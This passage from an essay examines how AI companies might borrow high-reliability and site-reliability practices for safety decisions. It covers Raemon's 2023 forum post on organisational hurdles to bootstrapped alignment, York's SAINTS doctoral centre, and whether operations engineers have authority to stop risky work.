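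His warning most relevant to catastrophic risk was that if many companies depend on the same few AI platforms during an outage, they will rely on "correlated ways of responding". A hundred companies might normally handle a crisis in a hundred slightly different ways, and some would get it right, but they would lose that variety if they all consulted the same model.

A slide near the end of Murphy's presentation limits his advice to the period before artificial general intelligence, while most of the debate about catastrophe concerns what happens after that. He took the warnings about extinction seriously enough to quote them, but his practical suggestions were about how engineers could remain useful in their jobs.

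### Forum posts on high-reliability organizations

People concerned about advanced AI risk have also tried to connect the two groups. In *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, Raemon (2023), who works on the LessWrong website, examined a common plan in which AI companies use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Raemon asked whether a company could carry out this plan, leaving aside whether it is technically possible. At every step, the company would have to consider whether the next system was safe to run and be prepared to stop indefinitely if it wasn't.

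Stopping work is hard because managers need something for idle staff to do, employees worry about their jobs, and researchers who disagree can take their ideas to a competitor. Raemon therefore turned to research on high-reliability organizations, including a group of five American hospitals that reported far fewer serious safety incidents after about eight years of effort. Raemon was unsure whether to believe the figures, but noted that some people expected transformative AI in less time than that.

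Researchers and middle managers at AI companies agreed that the organisational problems mattered but seemed to feel less urgency. Raemon guessed that they would rank the issue among their top seven priorities, but thought it needed to be in the top three. This is an impression from conversations, but it suggests that researchers had neglected practitioner knowledge rather than studied it and found it irrelevant.

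Some of the best suggestions came from readers with experience in other fields. One thought that companies designing computer chips and self-driving cars were a better model than aircraft carriers, because they also build new things and must avoid serious mistakes. These companies often have a testing team that is larger than the design team and is rewarded for finding important faults. Another reader described quality engineers in regulated factories, who can veto any change, even a small one.

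A third reader warned about rules on paper. The reader's wife had worked with dangerous viruses in a high-security laboratory where everyone had passed a month of training. When a protective suit signalled that its filter or battery needed replacing, people sometimes decided it could wait. They had grown confident because nothing had gone wrong.

Raemon spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded people at the companies did not put more emphasis on high reliability, but the effort gradually stopped. Anthropic published its first scaling policy later in 2023, with safety levels loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories, but there is no evidence that the post influenced it. The discussion was also about aircraft carriers, hospitals and factories, so even in a forum full of programmers, the people who keep software running were not the obvious experts to ask.

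### The doctoral centre at York

The University of York is taking a longer-term approach by training doctoral students in the safety of AI systems at its SAINTS centre, with public money from UK Research and Innovation. Students combine technical work with subjects such as law and philosophy. Ibrahim Habli, one of the York critics of AI safety cases, directs the centre.

The centre avoids a weakness of the other attempts, which depend on a few people who know both fields. Its students can learn the methods of safety engineering and the arguments about AI together, before they form professional habits in either field. But the first students started only in 2024, and a British doctorate usually takes three to four years, so it is too early to judge the centre by what its graduates do. It also trains safety researchers, not people who work on call, and it may do more to bring aviation and nuclear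 engineering into the debate than to bring in web operations.

### Risk decisions or keeping services running

These attempts don't show whether an AI company that hires operations engineers also uses their knowledge when deciding which risks to take. Most of the public evidence is about their work keeping services running. Underwood described the scaling policy as the work of the whole company, and senior executives normally judge Anthropic's risk reports. The executives may well consult the head of reliability, but nothing published shows that they do.

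The two kinds of work partly overlap. Underwood mentioned the live checks that stop people from using a model to cause harm, and noted that a faulty check can shut down every conversation. A faulty check can also let everything through. An engineer who keeps these checks working is therefore reducing the risk of misuse, even if they are never invited to discuss it. But someone else chose the safeguard, and the engineer may have no say in whether it is enough.

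A better test is whether an operations engineer has the power to stop something. Google's error budgets give reliability engineers a form of this power over new releases. Readers of Raemon's post mentioned industries with a "Stop Work Authority", which lets any employee halt work that seems unsafe. Someone replied that this was "definitely my dream" for AI companies but still several steps away.

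OpenAI took one of those steps when it told responders to pause an activity if they could not quickly rule out a severe alert. This lets the people on call make a decision about risk, but only after an alarm has gone off. They have no comparable role in deciding whether the activity should begin.
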